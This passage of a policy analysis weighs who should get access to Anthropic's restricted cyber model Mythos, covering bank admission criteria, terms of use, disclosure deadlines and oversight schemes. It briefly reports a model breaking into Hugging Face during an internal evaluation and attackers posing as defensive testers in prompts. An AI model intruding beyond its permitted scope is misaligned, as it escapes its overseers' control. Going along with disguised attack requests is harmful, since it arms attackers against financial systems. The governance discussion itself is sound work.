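The group apparently kept its access for up to two weeks. Unless Anthropic knew about this before Bloomberg asked, its monitoring was too slow for a model this dangerous. The lack of known damage is only mildly reassuring, since these users were reportedly not trying to break into anything. They also gained only the use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off, whereas a thief who copied the model's weights could keep using it indefinitely. Approved users never receive the weights, so admitting more of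 them adds little to the risk of the weights being stolen.

### Whom to admit first

A developer could rank applicants by five criteria: how widely other organisations use their software, how much the financial system depends on them, whether they can fix what they find, how well they would protect the model, and their nationality. The table gives the likely answers for four kinds of institution.

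| Criterion | Global bank | Small bank | Foreign central bank | Payment operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do many others run its software? | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if members install its programs |
| Does the financial system depend on it? | Yes | Not on one alone | Yes, if it runs a payment system | Yes |
| Can it fix what it finds? | Usually | Often not, because suppliers own the code | Depends on its engineers | Yes, but it must test each change carefully |
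| Can it protect the model? | Usually | With help | Probably, but its government might demand access | Usually |
| Is its nationality an obstacle? | Depends on its home country | Depends on its home country | Often | Depends on its home country |

Ranking organizations by how widely their software is used puts Microsoft and the Linux Foundation first and all four of these institutions well behind. That made sense in April, when one repair by a software maker could protect thousands of banks. But it is a poor way to rank financial institutions, because a payment system can be critical even if nobody else runs its code.

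The financial system may depend heavily on an institution that is poorly equipped to repair its own software. A central bank, for example, may run its country's only system for large payments and have just a few engineers who understand it. It needs the model's findings more than a global bank does, but would take longer to act on them. Giving it access and help with repairs makes more sense than excluding it.

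Nationality often conflicts with the other criteria. The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from countries friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of fourteen of these countries, which includes India, Japan and several EU members but no country in Africa or Latin America. Poorer countries run much of the same software with fewer defences, so selecting by nationality may exclude some of the institutions that need the most help.

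Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing applicants include their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to give up access. A foreign central bank with excellent security might still be refused for both reasons if its country's intelligence service can order it to cooperate. This concern is legitimate, but it is about a country's laws, and an applicant's nationality or head office address is only a rough guide to those.

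The criteria work better if each is used for a different decision. Every user should have to meet a minimum standard of security. The institutions the financial system depends on most should get access first, and an institution's ability to make repairs should determine whether it gets the model itself or only a list of findings. Nationality should lead to closer checks where there is a specific danger of diversion. On this basis, payment operators would come first, followed by global banks. A foreign central bank that runs a payment system would be treated like any other operator for that system. A small bank would usually get findings from its software supplier.

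Anthropic's current rules come fairly close to this for small banks. A small bank can apply for Defense Access if it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys weekly. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. If the bank lacks the staff, it can hire a security company with Anthropic's approval to run the model and receive only reports that the company's staff have reviewed.

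According to Anthropic, a payment operator that wants the highest tier of access must explain which tests it cannot carry out in the tier below. Running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself. A central bank that applies as a government testing team must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance.

### The terms of use

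The published terms cover some of a financial authority's concerns in detail and say little about others.

**Permitted uses.** Even in the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. These bans are sensible for almost everyone. Taken literally, however, the ban on denial-of-service attacks would stop a payment operator from using Mythos to test whether an attacker could flood its system, even though an outage is what the operator fears.

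Anthropic keeps logs for 30 days, even for approved Mythos users, and by default a person must be able to review anything the automatic checks flag. A central bank that asks for an exploit against its own payment system is very likely to trigger those checks. Anthropic is preparing a way for eligible customers to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. A central bank has good reason to wait for that or seek an exemption, which some organisations already have.

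Babu reported for Reuters that the early Glasswing agreements contained confidentiality clauses because partners had asked for them. The partners worried that attackers would target them. Since May, they have been allowed to share findings with other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, subject to responsible disclosure rules. But sharing is voluntary, so a supervisor that wants to know what a bank found still has to ask.

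Anthropic has set deadlines for publishing flaws that it finds itself in others' software. It currently allows 90 days before publication in normal cases. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can get an extension.

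Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow software makers, but they also create a risk for banks. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, well within 30 days, but that average excludes the many flaws that are still unpatched. If Anthropic publishes those on schedule, attackers may learn of flaws that banks cannot fix, but if it delays, software makers have less reason to hurry. In June the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings had already passed the 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic reserves the right to deviate from its deadlines. After a patch, it normally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, or longer if the fix is unusually hard to install, as fixes to payment systems often are.

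These deadlines do not bind a bank that uses Mythos to find a flaw in a supplier's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws that OpenAI itself discovers. Anthropic's programme rules allow users to report flaws they find in a supplier's software but do not clearly require it. A duty to tell the software's maker within a few days would be a reasonable condition of access, because a bank has little commercial reason to report a flaw that endangers its competitors.

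**Liability.** OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes applicants' answers and attestations part of their contract, so a false answer could put a customer in breach. Anthropic's programme guide does not explain who would pay if an attacker misused a bank's account, or if the model missed a flaw that later stopped payments. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the company's checks with the customer checks required of banks, and wonders whether their purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits. They could easily serve both purposes. A fair contract would make users responsible for their own accounts and the developer responsible for its vendors, where the April leak occurred.

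Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. In the two higher tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit temporarily loses access in every workspace, so an administrator's mistake could interrupt a bank's whole testing programme. A developer needs to be able to cut off a suspicious account at once, but the user should then get a reason and a quick review by someone who did not make the decision. At present, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which is not the same as an appeal.

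### Who should decide?

The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, but it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its rivals miss and advertise that it did. CrowdStrike defended the restrictions in April, but it was a Glasswing partner and stood to gain from them. Its argument that the developer should make the model safe and security companies should govern its use may still be right.

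Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so it both supplies security companies and competes with them. It has a financial reason to admit large customers first, because a big bank may spend more on AI in a month than a small country's central bank does in a year. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has favoured applicants for this reason. It could help dispel this suspicion by publishing how many organisations of each type it has accepted and refused.

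A government can consider the public interest, but it has its own conflicts of interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate AI companies while depending on them for operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. The clearest example is the United States, which uses Mythos, helps decide who else may use it, and is fighting its developer, Anthropic, in court. RUSI adds that President Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of Anthropic would lose money if it kept the company's best model off the market.

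The combination of roles also looks bad to other countries. Anthropic says it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military or intelligence customers, yet its engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. A foreign central bank that failed Anthropic's checks could fairly ask whether the company had rejected it because of its security or its nationality.

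Financial supervisors would face a smaller version of this conflict. Suppose a central bank uses Mythos every week to search its payment system for flaws, and then has to decide whether Anthropic, as a supplier to banks, meets its standards. Even without a threat from Anthropic, the central bank might go easy on the company because it wants the next model early. The central bank could reduce this risk by keeping the staff who use the model apart from those who supervise its developer, testing a second model regularly, and obtaining access under a law or a long contract instead of as a favour. The last precaution is probably the most effective, because a supervisor with a legal right to the model has less reason to please the company.

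#### Published criteria

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access. Anthropic's October rules answer part of this. They list the certificates, background checks and security controls required for each tier, but an applicant cannot predict how Anthropic will judge its country's "legal and regulatory environment", or what the US government will think of its application for the highest tier.

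Some secrecy is justified because a hostile group could use a complete list of checks to build a convincing front company. A Chinese state-sponsored group has already posed as defensive testers in its prompts to one of Anthropic's models. The developer could publish its criteria but keep its verification methods private, much as banks do when they screen customers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a step that a company could take without waiting for a law. It would record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and what happened afterwards, and publish a summary. Their proposal is mainly about training and releasing models, but the same record would suit a decision to refuse a payment operator access. It would also show how often a challenge had changed the outcome, which is a better measure of a review process than the number of reviews.

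#### International testing before release

An international body could balance the interests of several countries. Bailey said in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank of England wanted stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment. In August he told the G20 that safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026).

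Under the proposal, several countries could share one set of tests instead of each asking the developer for the same access, and a central bank without its own experts could use the results. But Bailey has not specified who would do the testing, who would see the results, or what result would stop a release. The FSB has no authority over AI developers, and China's membership would again make frank discussion difficult.

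The G7 would be a more practical place to start. Its cyber expert group, which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, planned in July to speed up and expand its work on AI. According to Chatham House, there were also attempts at the G7 summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. Such a club could agree on tests fairly quickly, but it would leave out most of the world and could widen the gap between countries that have these models and those that don't.

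The United States would also have to cooperate, and its September request to keep new models from AISI shows that it might not. Even if the testing scheme succeeded, governments would learn only how dangerous a model is. They would still have to agree on who may use it, which is harder because countries would be competing for earlier access.

### A scheme modelled on bank regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against risky assets and began to watch for risks that build up across many banks at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to groups of defenders with prepared plans. Riskier models would also need stronger safeguards, as riskier loans require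 more capital.

Mehta estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do by multiplying three numbers:

risk = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with a computing score of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 has a risk score of 40. If the developer confines the model so that its reach falls to 0.05, the risk score drops to 4. Mehta would set a minimum for reach, so that a powerful model in a sealed environment never counts as harmless.

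A second measure adds up the hours experts spend trying to break the model, giving more weight to independent testers with deep access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of ordinary use. Under this rule, a developer could not satisfy the regulator by inviting hundreds of outsiders to try the filtered version. A third measure tracks how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

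Requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry rise quickly, and the largest developers would face the strictest rules. The clearing house would also look for problems that several companies share, such as a jailbreak that works on two developers' models in the same month. Bank supervisors have a similar concern about a software component that twenty banks use.

The comparison with banking has limits, several of which Mehta acknowledges. Auditors cannot check a model's capabilities the way they check a bank's balance sheet. Markets do not constantly reprice an AI developer's risk as they do a bank's, and AI advances in weeks or months while credit cycles last years. No institution can recall a hacking model that has already spread, so there is no equivalent to a central bank lending money in a panic.

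Developers would also have a reason to manipulate the scores. Banks manipulated their own risk calculations, and regulators eventually limited how far a bank's estimate could fall below a standard one. Mehta proposes a similar standard calculation for AI, which the scheme would need because small changes in a subjective score for autonomy could greatly reduce a developer's obligations.

Mehta designed the scheme for models that developers use internally, so it would not determine which banks get Mythos. It would cover an earlier and less regulated stage. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face in July was in an internal evaluation, so rules that start at public release would have come too late.

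Mehta warns that a government official with this much power over AI companies could use safety reports for surveillance, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Mehta therefore wants legal limits on how the reports are used, review by courts, and a scheme that expires unless the legislature renews it. Any government that helps choose a model's users should accept similar limits.

Access decisions could also use a trigger fixed in advance. For example, a developer might promise to open a restricted model to many more verified defenders once an open-weight model matched it in independent tests. Attackers would have a comparable tool by then, so keeping those defenders out would protect much less. AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have met that condition for Mythos 5, though a fair trigger would need tests on more than three simulated networks.
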